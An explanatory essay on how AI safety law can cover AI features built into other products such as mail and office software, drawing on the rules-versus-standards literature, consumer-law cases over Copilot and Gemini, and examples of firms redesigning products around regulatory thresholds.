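# How safety obligations can attach to AI built into other products

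## What does it mean for AI to arrive inside another product?

Embedded AI is an AI capability that a firm supplies as a feature or component of a product with other uses, such as the summary above a long email thread or the drafting panel in a word processor. The product that contains the capability is the host product. Many of the newest features run on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products.

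Governments that want to attach safety obligations to AI have to decide which of these features their laws cover. A chatbot with its own name, price and website is a fairly easy case. A new button in a program that people installed years ago for some other reason is harder, because the law could apply to the program, the button, the model behind the button or a particular person's use of it.

### A mail program gets an assistant

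Suppose the maker of a mail and calendar program with 50 million users adds an AI assistant in an update. The assistant summarises long threads and drafts replies. When the user asks, it can also send a message, accept a meeting or delete a folder. The mail company licenses the model from an AI company, but its own engineers wrote the model's instructions and connected it to the mailbox.

The unit of regulation is the thing that a law measures or classifies. The mail program offers five candidates.

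| Unit | In the mail program | Something a law could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The general-purpose model that the mail company licenses | Computing power that went into training |
| Feature | The assistant | Whether it can send mail without confirmation |
| Host product | The mail and calendar program | Product category, number of users |
| Use | A clinic's staff sorting patients' messages by their summaries | Whether the task affects health |
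| Firm | The mail company | Annual revenue |

What an AI safety law covers depends on whether it applies to the product, the use or the model. Suppose a clinic's receptionist uses AI summaries of patients' emails to decide whom to call back first, and one summary leaves out a mention of chest pain. A law based on product category could miss this risk, because mail software looks harmless as a category. A law based on use can distinguish the clinic from someone summarizing an email about lunch plans. A law based on the model also covers every other program that runs on the same model, but does little to address clinics specifically.

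An AI feature in one product can also work on content from another. Google lets administrators switch its Gemini assistant on or off for each service in Workspace, its office suite for organisations. But an employee whose organisation has switched Gemini off in Drive and Docs can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet, according to Google's help pages for administrators.

Responsibility for the assistant is divided among three roles. The model developer trains the model. The integrator, here the mail company, builds it into the host product. The deployer, here the clinic, uses the result professionally. The term "deployer" comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which also uses "provider" for whoever places an AI system on the market under its own name. One firm can hold two roles, as Google does by developing Gemini and building it into Gmail. Mozilla is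 closer to the imaginary mail company, since the sidebar of its Firefox browser offers a choice of chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*.

Each party knows different things. The developer knows how the model performed in testing but has probably never heard of the clinic. The mail company knows which permissions the assistant has. Only the clinic knows that a missed line might concern a heart attack.

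### How recent features arrived, and who could refuse them

The imaginary update is ordinary for 2025 and 2026. Users of the real products could usually decline, though the drawbacks of declining varied a lot.

On 16 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it was adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, the household subscriptions that include Word, Excel and Outlook. Most of the 84 million consumer subscribers would get access, and existing subscribers in most markets would get it automatically when they updated their apps. The US price went up by $3 a month. Microsoft added settings that disable Copilot in apps such as Word and Excel, and for a limited time it let existing subscribers with recurring billing move to "Classic" plans without it.

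Whether subscribers knew about the Classic plans is now in dispute. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, and showed them the Classic plan only once they had begun to cancel. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 into how Microsoft presented the subscription changes, and stresses on its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), that it has made no finding. Both cases fall under consumer law and concern what customers knew about plans and prices, not whether the assistant is safe.

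Gmail is the closest real match to the imaginary program. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced free thread summaries, drafting and suggested replies for the service, which has 3 billion users, starting in the United States. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) dates the announcement to 8 January 2026. *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that the summaries were live worldwide by mid-June. On 10 November, Google (2026) extended summaries and drafting to all adult Workspace users, on by default, with separate off settings for users and administrators.

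Turning off Gemini in Gmail may remove more than the user wants. *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail* (Ellis, 2026) explains that Gmail has no separate switch for Gemini, so the user has to turn off all "smart features". This also removes the sorting of mail into tabs, suggested text, quick replies, and the cards that show travel and package details. Much of this existed before Gemini. Ellis also points out that the summaries appear without anyone asking for them, so a person who ignores the assistant still receives its output.

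Before iOS 18.3, the iPhone software released in early 2025, users had to opt in to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. According to the release notes quoted by 9to5Mac, iOS 18.3 enables the features by default during set-up, and users who do not want them must turn them off in settings.

Mozilla, by contrast, gave Firefox 148 a single switch that blocks both current and future AI features, and the choice persists through later updates. That version came out on 24 February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026).

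### What embedding changes for a regulator

Duties under product law often depend on a sale, but an assistant that comes with an update has no invoice or packaging of its own. Microsoft's case is unusual because it also offered a Classic plan without Copilot, which made the price difference visible. In Australia, a Personal subscription cost A$159 a year with Copilot and A$109 without, according to the ACCC. Gmail's basic summaries are free, so there is no sale to which such duties could attach.

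When a company adds AI to a product without a new sale, users have no purchase at which to compare models and read warnings, as they would when buying a chainsaw. A mail program may gain an assistant in an overnight update, and an employee may have no say because the administrator chooses for everyone. Regulators who rely on warnings and informed choice have to require them at some other point, such as when the assistant first runs or first requests permission to send something.

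The feature has several makers. If the assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the fault may lie in the model, in the mail company's instructions to it, or in the permissions that the clinic's administrator granted. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, Glauner (2021) criticized the first draft of the EU AI Act on these grounds, arguing that AI is usually a small part of a larger system and that a law aimed at that part across all sectors would produce disputes over who is responsible. Glauner proposed relying on the existing laws for each kind of use and adapting them where necessary. That is plausible for cars and medical devices, which have such laws, but it helps much less with a mail program, which has no safety regulator of its own even though a clinic may use it to sort patients.

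An embedded feature's purpose is also only part of the whole product's purpose. Some laws classify a product by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the maker states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The mail company's documents cover managing mail and appointments but not triage, which the company may never have thought of.

Finally, the feature changes after release. When Google announced the new Gmail in January 2026, it said that its drafting tool would begin to take context from the user's other Google apps a month later. In April it introduced a layer beneath all its generative features in Workspace which, according to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence with admin controls* (2026), grounds them in the user's data across Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. The drafting button can look the same while the system behind it reads much more data. An integrator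 can also replace the model without changing anything the user sees. A safety test done at release may therefore be out of date within months, and a law that requires only one examination of the product will leave later changes unexamined.

### The trigger and the duty

A law that imposes obligations has two parts that are easy to confuse. The trigger is the condition that determines whether an obligation applies. The duty is what the law requires once the trigger is met.

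Either part can be a rule or a standard. A rule, or bright line, is fixed before people act, like a speed limit. A standard gets its content case by case, after people have acted, as when a court decides whether a driver took "reasonable care". The engineering norms that committees publish are different and are called technical standards. The two parts can be combined in four ways. The provisions below are invented for the mail program.

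| Trigger | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rule | A program with over 10 million users must ask each user before it turns an assistant on. |
| Rule | Standard | The maker of a program with over 10 million users must take reasonable care that its assistant does not harm them. |
| Standard | Rule | If an assistant poses a significant risk, its maker must keep a log of its actions for six months. |
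| Standard | Standard | Anyone whose assistant could foreseeably hurt others must take reasonable care to prevent it. |

Under the first two provisions, the mail company knows its legal position before it ships the update. Under the last two, it must judge the risk itself and may learn years later that a court disagrees, but it also cannot avoid the obligations by staying just below a numerical threshold. Rules and standards place different burdens on different people at different times, which matters when choosing between them.

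The trigger comes first because even a strict duty has no effect on a firm that the trigger leaves out. Much of the argument about embedded AI is therefore about triggers, even when it seems to be about how much testing is enough.

Every trigger also depends on what is being counted, which is sometimes left unstated. A threshold of "over 10 million users" could refer to users of the host product or users of the AI feature. The mail program has 50 million users, well over the threshold, but only three million of them may ever press the assistant's button. If the program also shows summaries to people who never asked for them, as Gmail does, somebody must decide whether those people are users of the assistant. A drafter who doesn't define the unit unintentionally makes a bright-line rule depend on a standard, which takes judgment to apply.

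### Why "artificial intelligence" makes a poor trigger

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues against the obvious trigger for an AI law, which is that the product contains AI. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019), revised after the European Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021, starts from the four things a law's scope has to settle, which are what it regulates, whom, where and when. The paper deals with the first of these, the material scope. Schuett considers who should bear the obligations a hard question that needs its own paper, and with embedded AI that question is at least half of the problem.

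Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles and from good legislative practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive (covering cases that the law's purpose does not require) or under-inclusive (missing cases that it does). It must be precise enough that one can tell whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with the information they normally have, and flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes.

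Existing definitions of AI do badly on the first three. Many refer to human intelligence, itself a disputed idea, or to machines that achieve goals, which takes in a program that plays games. The same wording can leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goals. The Commission's 2021 draft listed techniques, among them "statistical approaches", and Glauner objected that software which calculates an average would count as AI. (The final Act dropped that list.)

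Schuett argues against leaving courts to define "AI", even though they handle vague words all the time, because some words are vaguer than others and "AI" is among the vaguest. Judges would also face the same problem, since the definition they developed over many cases would have to meet the same six requirements. Schuett concedes that judges might do it better, and attributes the disagreement partly to legal tradition.

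Two software makers have already faced this difficulty on a small scale, because an off switch for AI also needs a defined scope. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* notes that "AI is a broad term", excludes the older machine learning that ranks and classifies things, and lists the features the switch covers, such as translations and link previews. Gmail's switch, as Ellis describes it, turns off mail sorting along with the new assistant. That is too broad for someone who only wants to remove Gemini, and people may well leave the assistant on for that reason.

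Schuett proposes starting with the risk that the law is meant to reduce and defining the law's scope by what causes that risk, which can be how the system was made, what people use it for, or what it can do. These three triggers give different results for the mail program. A trigger that names a technique, such as supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), could cover an ordinary spam filter. A trigger that lists risky applications would leave out mail but might cover the clinic. A trigger based on capability fits the assistant best. Schuett similarly notes that a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays has a very different risk profile from one that can buy things. The mail assistant is harmless when it summarises a thread about dinner, but much less so when it sends messages in the user's name.

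By Schuett's scoring, which the paper admits is subjective, none of the three kinds avoids under-inclusiveness, and only applications avoid over-inclusiveness. Schuett therefore recommends combining them, for example in a law covering facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning. Combining them makes a law narrower and more precise, but each added condition can only shrink the set of systems covered, so it cannot fix under-inclusiveness. A maker who changes the training method would no longer be covered, even while selling the police the same service. Embedded AI makes this worse, because integrators routinely change models, permissions and features, often for reasons unrelated to the law.

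## When does a rule work better than a standard?

Under a rule, a legislature or agency decides once most of what a safety law requires of a mail assistant, while a standard leaves those decisions to each company and then to the courts. Economists of law have compared the costs of the two approaches since the 1970s, and their main finding is that rules work better when the same question comes up often.

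### Deciding before or after

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow makes the argument most fully in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes the two only by whether the law's content is set before or after people act, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. A rule about water pollution might list the substances that nobody may discharge. A standard might forbid the discharge of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether a particular chemical was hazardous.

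The list takes more work to write, because somebody must first study which chemicals are dangerous and in what amounts. After that it is easy to use, since the factory owner and the judge need only look the chemical up. With the standard, the government doesn't have to do that study, but every factory that wants to obey the law has to do some study of its own and guess how a court would rule. If there is a dispute, the court has to study the question again.

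Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, argues that cheap guidance also improves conduct, because fewer people give up harmless activities out of fear or go ahead with harmful ones expecting no punishment. A court applying a standard may draw finer distinctions than any list, but these affect conduct only if people could foresee them.

The government pays to write a rule once, but the savings recur every time somebody uses it, so the case for a rule is stronger when it will be used often. Kaplow's example is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Many small businesses handle them, few could work out the environmental effects themselves, and all would be paying for the same answer. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, studying the effects might cost more than the rule would save.

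Frequency here means how often people engage in the conduct the law covers, which can be very different from how often they go to court over it. A rule can guide thousands of firms that never go to court, so a small number of lawsuits over AI features would be poor evidence that a rule about them was unnecessary.

The comparison also depends on who takes legal advice, as the law professor Eric Posner explains in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, restating Kaplow's model. If nobody takes advice under either form, the legislature compares the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If everybody takes advice, the legislature must add their legal bills to the cost of the standard. If people look up rules but do not study case law, which Posner finds plausible, the rule has a further advantage, because better-informed people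 take better precautions. A large mail company has lawyers and will get advice either way. A two-person firm that adds an AI button to a booking calendar probably will not study case law, and a vague duty may have no effect on it until something goes wrong.

Real laws lie somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a spectrum along which a law can move without any change in its wording. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour becomes more like a standard if judges often excuse speeding for reasons that drivers cannot predict. A landlord's duty to provide "habitable" flats becomes more like a rule once courts hold that a flat without heating is never habitable. If everyone knows that judges will rely on a particular government study, Kaplow counts the law as nearly a rule. A duty of reasonable care could be quite predictable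 for the mail company if courts were known to follow a published list of tests.

A standard takes less work to write than a rule, and it can become a rule as courts decide cases. Kaplow objects that this mostly postpones the work of writing the rule and leaves people without guidance in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if it brings useful information, but a court case usually adds a single example, and a study commissioned at the start would often provide more. This is a good objection where the facts are stable, as they are for dry-cleaning fluid. It is weaker for AI features, because no study can examine an assistant that nobody has built yet.

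### Detail is a separate choice

Ehrlich and Richard Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treats the choice between rules and standards as one between precision and generality. The legal scholar Colin Diver, who wrote about the precision of administrative rules in 1983, asked three things of a rule: whether its words mean the same to everyone, whether people can apply it without undue trouble, and whether it produces the conduct the policy calls for. These aims can conflict. A threshold of 10 million users is clear and fairly easy to apply, but the number of users is a weak indicator of how dangerous an assistant is.

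Kaplow treats detail as a separate question from timing. Tax codes are rules, yet they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to name the right tax. Courts applying a standard also don't consider everything. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, neither side pays for many expert studies, and the judge doesn't spend weeks on the case.

A simple rule could require the mail assistant to ask before it sends any message. A more detailed rule could require this only if the message has an attachment, is addressed to a new recipient or goes to more than five people. A standard can also be simple, like "reasonable care", or list a dozen factors for a judge to weigh.

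Detailed rules are worthwhile when the harm from different activities varies a lot and people can easily find out which category they are in. People also choose whether to learn the details. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on the routes that trucks with hazardous cargo may take. Most drivers ignore them, and the few who regularly carry such cargo learn them well. High spending on compliance and widespread ignorance of a law are therefore both weak evidence that it is too complicated. Detailed rules on assistants that can make payments would likewise concern only the companies that offer them.

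The costs change when courts have to check the details. If a law distinguished assistants by how the underlying model arrived at its draft, every dispute would need experts, even if the distinction had not led any company to change its product. Kaplow argues more generally that companies buy information only when it is useful to them, whereas a court must pay for it in every case that depends on it.

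Any rule, however detailed, will misclassify some cases. In a 1991 book that Kaplow cites, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains that a rule rests on a generalisation and still applies where the generalisation is false. If officials went back to the rule's purpose each time, they would be applying a standard. The threshold of 10 million users is over-inclusive if it covers a popular mail program whose assistant only corrects spelling, and under-inclusive if it leaves out a small program that 4,000 clinics use to sort messages from patients. Lawmakers can add exceptions for both, but this makes the rule longer and harder to apply.

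### A worked example

The argument so far fits into one formula:

total cost = cost of writing + n × (compliance and enforcement cost per product + loss from misclassification per product)

Here n is the number of products the law might apply to. The loss from misclassification is the harm done by dangerous products the law leaves out, plus the money wasted on harmless products it covers. The amounts below are invented.

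| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compliance and enforcement per product | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss from misclassification per product | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| Total per product | 200,000 | 260,000 |

The rule costs 9 million more to write and saves 60,000 on each product, so the two forms cost the same when

n = (10,000,000 − 1,000,000) ÷ (260,000 − 200,000) = 150

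The rule and the standard each cost 40 million at 150 products. With only 20 products, the rule costs 14 million and the standard 6.2 million. With 1,000, the rule costs 210 million and the standard 261 million. The rule costs less for large numbers of products because it is much cheaper to apply, even though its misclassifications cost more than twice as much.

This result changes if companies react to the rule by redesigning their products to fall just outside it, as makers of other regulated goods have done. If the rule's loss from misclassification rises from 150,000 to 250,000 per product, the rule costs 300,000 per product against 260,000 for the standard. The rule also costs more to write, so the standard is cheaper for any number of products. At a loss of 200,000, the break-even point moves from 150 products to 900, and at 210,000 there is no break-even point. Kaplow acknowledges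 this problem in the case of tax evasion, where more detail in advance can help people get around the law. Provisions against avoidance can reduce the problem, but they make the rule less certain.

The formula also assumes that a rule is written only once. If the government has to rewrite the rule when technology changes, and each version costs 10 million, each rewrite raises the break-even point by 167 products. The standard, meanwhile, should become cheaper to apply as courts decide cases that others can follow.

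The formula adds the government's cost of writing the law to the cost of finding out what it means for companies, most of which the companies pay. An agency that considered only its drafting budget would choose the standard at every n. Kaplow, citing Diver, notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about private ones. Legislators may also consider campaign contributions, and clear laws can reduce the demand for lawyers.

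### Too much care or too little

Some of the loss under a standard comes from companies misjudging what it requires. John Calfee and Richard Craswell studied this in the 1980s for negligence, where a person who fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting harm. As Kaplow summarises their finding, a company just below the required level of care may owe a great deal, while one just above it owes nothing. Companies unsure of the required level therefore tend to take too much care, because a little extra is a cheap way to avoid a large bill. If they are very uncertain, they may take too little.

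Another example, with invented figures in millions, shows how both can happen. The mail company can test its assistant in three ways before release.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Exhaustive | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Ordinary testing has the lowest total cost. If the company knew that courts would accept ordinary testing, it would choose it, pay 2 million and owe nothing. But if the company thinks there is a 60% chance that a court will demand exhaustive testing, ordinary testing costs it 2 million plus 60% of 2 million in liability, or 3.2 million. Exhaustive testing costs 3 million with no risk of liability, so the company does more testing than is worthwhile.

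Suppose instead that courts are so unpredictable that a company with no testing loses only 30% of the time, one with ordinary testing 20%, and one with exhaustive testing 10%. The company's expected costs are now 1.8 million, 2.4 million and 3.15 million, so it does no testing, and the total cost to society rises from 4 million to 6 million.

The excessive care in the example depends on a negligent company having to pay for all the harm. According to Kaplow, Marcel Kahan showed in 1989 that the distortion would disappear if companies paid only for the additional harm their negligence caused. In the case with the 60% chance, the company that did ordinary testing would then owe 0.5 million if it lost. Its expected cost would fall to 2.3 million, making ordinary testing the cheapest choice.

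Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, may push companies the same way. Korobkin suggests that it might affect rules and standards differently. In the case of the clinic whose receptionist relied on a summary that left out chest pain, a judge who knows that the patient had a heart attack may find it hard to believe that ordinary testing was enough. A company that expects this will test more or remove the summaries. Under a rule that lists the required tests, the judge only has to check whether the company did them.

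### When only the company knows its costs

Kaplow assumes that the government can find out what precautions cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop this assumption. In their model, a precaution is cheap for some companies and expensive for others, and the regulator cannot tell which companies are which. Its benefit to other people falls between the two costs, so the regulator would like only the low-cost companies to take it, but has to set one requirement for all.

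The model uses the capital that banks must hold as its example, but it applies to safety requirements generally. Suppose the precaution is a confirmation step before a mail assistant sends anything, and each company that adds it creates a benefit of 100,000 for other people. The step costs some companies 40,000 and others 200,000. A regulator that uses a rule must decide based on what it believes beforehand. If a share p of companies has low costs, the average cost is 200,000 − 160,000p, which is below 100,000 when p is above 62.5%. The regulator should therefore require the step if it thinks more than 62.5% of companies can add it cheaply.

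With a standard, the regulator announces that assistants must send mail safely, watches what companies do, and only then decides what "safely" means. The advantage of waiting is that if most companies have added the step, the regulator can infer that it is cheap and require it of the rest. The drawback is that companies have to guess what will be required. Some spend money on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and others have to change a finished product, which costs more than building it correctly the first time. The expense of late changes does give companies that can add the step cheaply a reason to act early, which makes them easier to identify.

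Standards work less well when a single company dominates the market. Suppose the safety step would cost the company only 40,000, but adding it after release would cost another 80,000. If the company releases the assistant without the step, requiring it would cost 120,000 for a benefit of 100,000, so the regulator no longer has a reason to insist. The company can foresee this and leave the step out. If adding it late cost only 20,000 more, the total would be 60,000 and the regulator could still credibly demand it. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the regulator is better off with a rule when late changes are expensive and one company is very large, because a rule lets the regulator move first.

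Embedded AI has features of both situations. A few integrators are very large, and Google's choice about confirmation in Gmail would probably influence what regulators consider normal for email. But a company can often add a confirmation step through a software update, which is much cheaper than changing a car. Adding a precaution costs more when the product is designed around not having it. For example, an assistant that people buy because it acts without asking would lose much of its value if it had to ask.

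A company can also influence a standard by being cautious. Kotowski and colleagues give the example of banks that avoid certain kinds of trading because they expect a ban, which makes regulators more likely to impose one. If software companies held back an AI feature while waiting for a decision, a regulator could conclude that they had little to lose from a ban.

Kotowski and colleagues' claim that rules are immune to strategic behaviour is true only within their model. They assume perfect enforcement and explicitly set aside the avoidance of rules, which Weisbach had written about in 1999. A company that cannot influence a rule by its conduct can still redesign its product to escape the rule, or lobby while the government is writing it. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore affects when and how companies behave strategically more than whether they do.

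Another way around the problem is to charge companies for the harm and let them decide whether to prevent it. In the example, if the regulator charged every company without the confirmation step 100,000, the low-cost companies would add the step and the others would pay. The regulator would not need to know any company's costs. Liability for all harm works similarly, but it is weak where a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Kotowski and colleagues give this as a reason why liability may be inadequate for banks, and the same could apply to a small integrator with a medical customer.

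### Similar features, varied uses

The case for rules on embedded AI is that many products contain nearly the same feature. Mail programs, word processors, note-taking apps and customer databases all have buttons that summarise and draft, often using one of a few general-purpose models. If each integrator paid lawyers to work out what reasonable care means for a drafting button, they would mostly be paying for the same advice. Small integrators, like the dry cleaners in Kaplow's example, need an answer and cannot afford to research it. Korobkin adds that more disputes settle under clear rules, because both sides expect the same result in court.

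The first argument for standards is that circumstances change. Korobkin describes a safety device that is too expensive to require one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses leaving it out becomes wrong as soon as the price falls, but a duty to install precautions that are worth their cost remains right. Embedded AI changes at least this fast. Within a month, Google extended Gmail's drafting tool to data from its other apps, so a rule written for an assistant that reads only one mailbox would have been out of date almost immediately.

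Kaplow replies that governments revise detailed regulations and tax codes regularly, and that a rule that will change later still gives guidance until then. Change is also a problem under a standard, because companies must predict how a court will treat technology that did not exist when it decided its last case. Kaplow's reply works best when someone is responsible for revising the rule and does so on time. An agency that can update a list every year can keep it current much more easily than a legislature that may not return to the subject for a decade.

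Uses also vary. Korobkin argues for standards because a class of disputes may involve so many combinations of facts that lawmakers would need a great many rules to cover them. A rule that covered every email summary, for example, would burden millions of people who face no danger. Lawmakers could instead list the dangerous uses, but they would have to anticipate them all.

Whether a rule or a standard works better depends on what the law regulates, because that determines how many similar cases it covers. A law about the assistant's design, such as the confirmation step, covers a decision that thousands of integrators make in much the same way, which favours a rule. A law about the use of summaries covers clinics, schools, landlords and courts, which have little in common. This favours a standard, unless one use is frequent enough to deserve its own rule. Summarising patients' messages might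 well be, since so many clinics receive them.

Korobkin also points out that a standard can be easy to follow if it refers to common practice. A manufacturer required to dispose of a by-product in a "commercially reasonable" way can do what others in the business do. This approach would be convenient for AI features but risky, because practice is new and companies copy one another. If nobody tests for missed symptoms, a duty to follow usual practice would not protect the patient with chest pain.

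### What would have to be measured

The models do not supply the numbers needed to choose between a rule and a standard for embedded AI. Regulators would need to know how many products a rule would cover before it had to be rewritten, and what a rule and a standard would each cost an integrator in advice, testing and paperwork. They would also need to know the loss from misclassification, both when the rule is new and after companies have had time to redesign their products. Kotowski and colleagues add three more quantities: how much the cost of a precaution varies between companies, how much more it costs to add after release, and how large the biggest companies are.

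Eric Posner doubts that this kind of calculation can guide lawmakers at all. To save on research, a legislature would first have to research whether a rule or a standard saves more, and before that whether this research was worth doing, and so on without end. If it did all the studies needed to choose between them, it would also learn what the law should require and might as well write the rule. Posner adds that legislatures don't behave like the model anyway, and generally copy earlier statutes, the common law or other countries' laws.

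The objection is strongest when the choice between a rule and a standard depends on exact figures, and often it does not. In the worked example, a legislature needs only a rough estimate of how many products will have the feature, because the rule is cheaper whether there are 600 or 2,000. A rough estimate of the loss from misclassification may not be enough, since an increase of 60,000 per product eliminated the rule's advantage.

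Before writing a rule, a regulator could estimate how well a proposed threshold separates dangerous AI features from the rest. It could sample features from both sides of the threshold and ask specialists which ones pose the danger that the law is meant to reduce. This would cost little compared with the rule, and if the threshold separated the features badly, the regulator could change the trigger before any company had designed a product around it. Repeating the exercise a year after the rule takes effect, with the same specialists and a new sample, would show how far companies had moved their products across the line.

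## How has bundling taken products out of a law's reach?

Companies often redesign products to fall just outside a law. A US excise tax applied to arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, so manufacturers made 17.9-inch arrows. Bundling can have the same effect without changing the regulated function. A company combines that function with something else and argues that the combination belongs in a category with lighter duties or none. Microsoft did this with a web browser, AT&T with telephone calls, and the video game publisher Electronic Arts with packs of random rewards. Courts and regulators treated the three very differently.

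### Redesigning products around a line

*A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) includes the arrows among several examples of tax-driven product innovation, in which a tax leads to new combinations of existing features. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, buyers could soon get a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and a new kind of motorcycle appeared, with three wheels and long benches for up to eight passengers.

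Gillitzer and colleagues treat a product as a combination of characteristics, such as a vehicle's carrying capacity and its style. In their model, the tax authority cannot set a separate rate for every possible vehicle, so it charges a higher rate on vehicles with more than a certain amount of style. Buyers who prefer plain vehicles choose the same ones as before, and those who care a great deal about style pay the higher tax. The buyers in between would have chosen more style, but now choose a vehicle exactly at the line, so products bunch there. The buyer who gives up the most style to do this is indifferent between the vehicle at the line and a much more stylish one taxed at the higher rate.

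The line may have been sound even though products bunched beside it. Gillitzer and colleagues show that when a government can use only a few tax rates, the best tax system generally includes such lines. A law that refers to products' characteristics covers new products automatically, without the rewriting that a list of product names would need.

Safety duties have much the same effect, except that the government collects no revenue from companies that stay above the line. Suppose a law requires a 500,000 audit of any mail assistant that can write to more than five people without asking the user. Limiting the assistant to five would cost company A 100,000 in lost sales, company B 400,000 and company C 900,000. A and B set the limit at five, and C pays for the audit. If most of the harm comes from mass mailings, A and B have each removed most of the danger for less than the price of an audit,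 and the law has worked. If a confidential file sent to five wrong people does about as much harm as one sent to six, A and B have given up useful features and 500,000 in sales between them, nobody has audited their assistants, and the public is hardly safer. Lawmakers therefore need to know how much less harm products do below the line, as well as how many companies change their products to get there.

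Japan sets fuel economy targets for cars that fall in steps as weight rises, so a car just below a step can face an easier target if its maker adds a few kilograms. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) used bunching analysis to measure how many cars makers had moved this way. If the steps had no influence on design, the number of cars at each weight would change smoothly, so an unusual cluster at the steps shows how many were moved. They found that weight had increased in response to the regulation. Ito and Sallee reported in a conference draft that 10% of vehicles in Japan bunched at the steps.

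They also followed individual models through redesigns under a related policy, which gave an incentive to cars whose fuel economy exceeded a target that fell in steps as weight rose. A maker could qualify by improving the engine, adding weight or doing some of each. The added weight had an unintended effect, because heavier cars do more harm to other people, for example in crashes. The draft put this harm at $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, or $700 million a year, which implies about 470,000 such cars annually. The estimate of harm changed between drafts, so the finding that cars became heavier is more reliable than the dollar figure.

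The Japanese rule was meant to save fuel, and weight was only a secondary attribute that determined how strict the target was. An AI law with lighter duties for features inside larger products would create a similar incentive. The secondary attribute would be inclusion in a larger product, which companies could easily gain by moving an assistant from a standalone app into a mail program.

### A web browser in Windows

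The best-known dispute about bundled software began with a complaint about an earlier bundle. In 1993 Novell, which sold a competitor to Microsoft's operating system MS-DOS, told the European Commission that Microsoft was using its popular Windows 3.11 to promote MS-DOS. Windows 3.11 was a separate product that provided a graphical interface. Novell said Microsoft's licences gave computer makers a financial reason to install both.

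Microsoft settled with the European and US authorities in July 1994. The US settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces like an order, and it took effect in 1995. One clause barred Microsoft from licensing Windows on condition that the computer maker also license another product, but a proviso said the clause "shall not be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products". The decree did not define "integrated".

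From July 1995 Microsoft supplied its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. Computer makers had to install it and could not remove it. The Justice Department went back to court in 1997 to seek a penalty of $1 million a day. The district judge found the clause Microsoft was accused of breaking too ambiguous to justify a penalty, but ordered the company to stop making the browser a condition of the Windows licence while the case continued. Microsoft and the department then agreed that Microsoft could comply by letting computer makers hide the browser's icon. The code stayed on the machine, and four lines of programming or an ordinary application such as the accounting program Quicken could still open the browser.

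The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, cancelled the order in June 1998. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), the three judges agreed that Microsoft had not received proper notice, and two went on to interpret the proviso. They reasoned that, on any reading, the decree had to forbid the bundle Novell had complained about and allow Windows 95, which combined an operating system and a graphical interface and which the decree itself treated as one product. Neither side's reading did both. The Justice Department's reading relied on whether Microsoft and its customers treated the browser as a separate product, and would also have prohibited Windows 95, at least while Microsoft still sold MS-DOS separately. Microsoft's reading would have allowed it to put two disks in one box and call them integrated.

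The majority's test had two conditions. The buyer must be unable to get the same result by buying the parts and combining them, so selling two disks in one box does not count. The combination must also have some technical value, which excludes parts that the maker has merely "bolted" together, for example by rigging Windows to crash when someone deletes the browser. The majority required only a plausible claim of some advantage and did not ask whether the combination was better overall, because the judges thought courts poorly equipped to assess software design and feared that mistakes would discourage innovation.

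Microsoft passed this test easily. Other programs could use the browser's code to display web pages without opening a separate browser, and Internet Explorer 4 improved parts of Windows unrelated to the web, such as previews of files on the hard disk. Although Microsoft supplied this version on its own CD for computer makers to install, the majority considered the products combined when Microsoft designed the code, which no computer maker could do, rather than at installation. The majority was therefore "inclined to conclude" that the integration was genuine, but left the district court free to reconsider the facts on a fuller record.

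Judge Patricia Wald dissented from this part of the decision. She thought the test would let Microsoft add word processors, spreadsheets and almost any other program to Windows, since it could always find some small technical advantage. In one of her examples, Microsoft gives a computer mouse a patented and modestly useful feature, designs Windows to work best with it and requires computer makers to buy the two together. The majority replied that a mouse was different, because an operating system does not become a different product when someone attaches another mouse.

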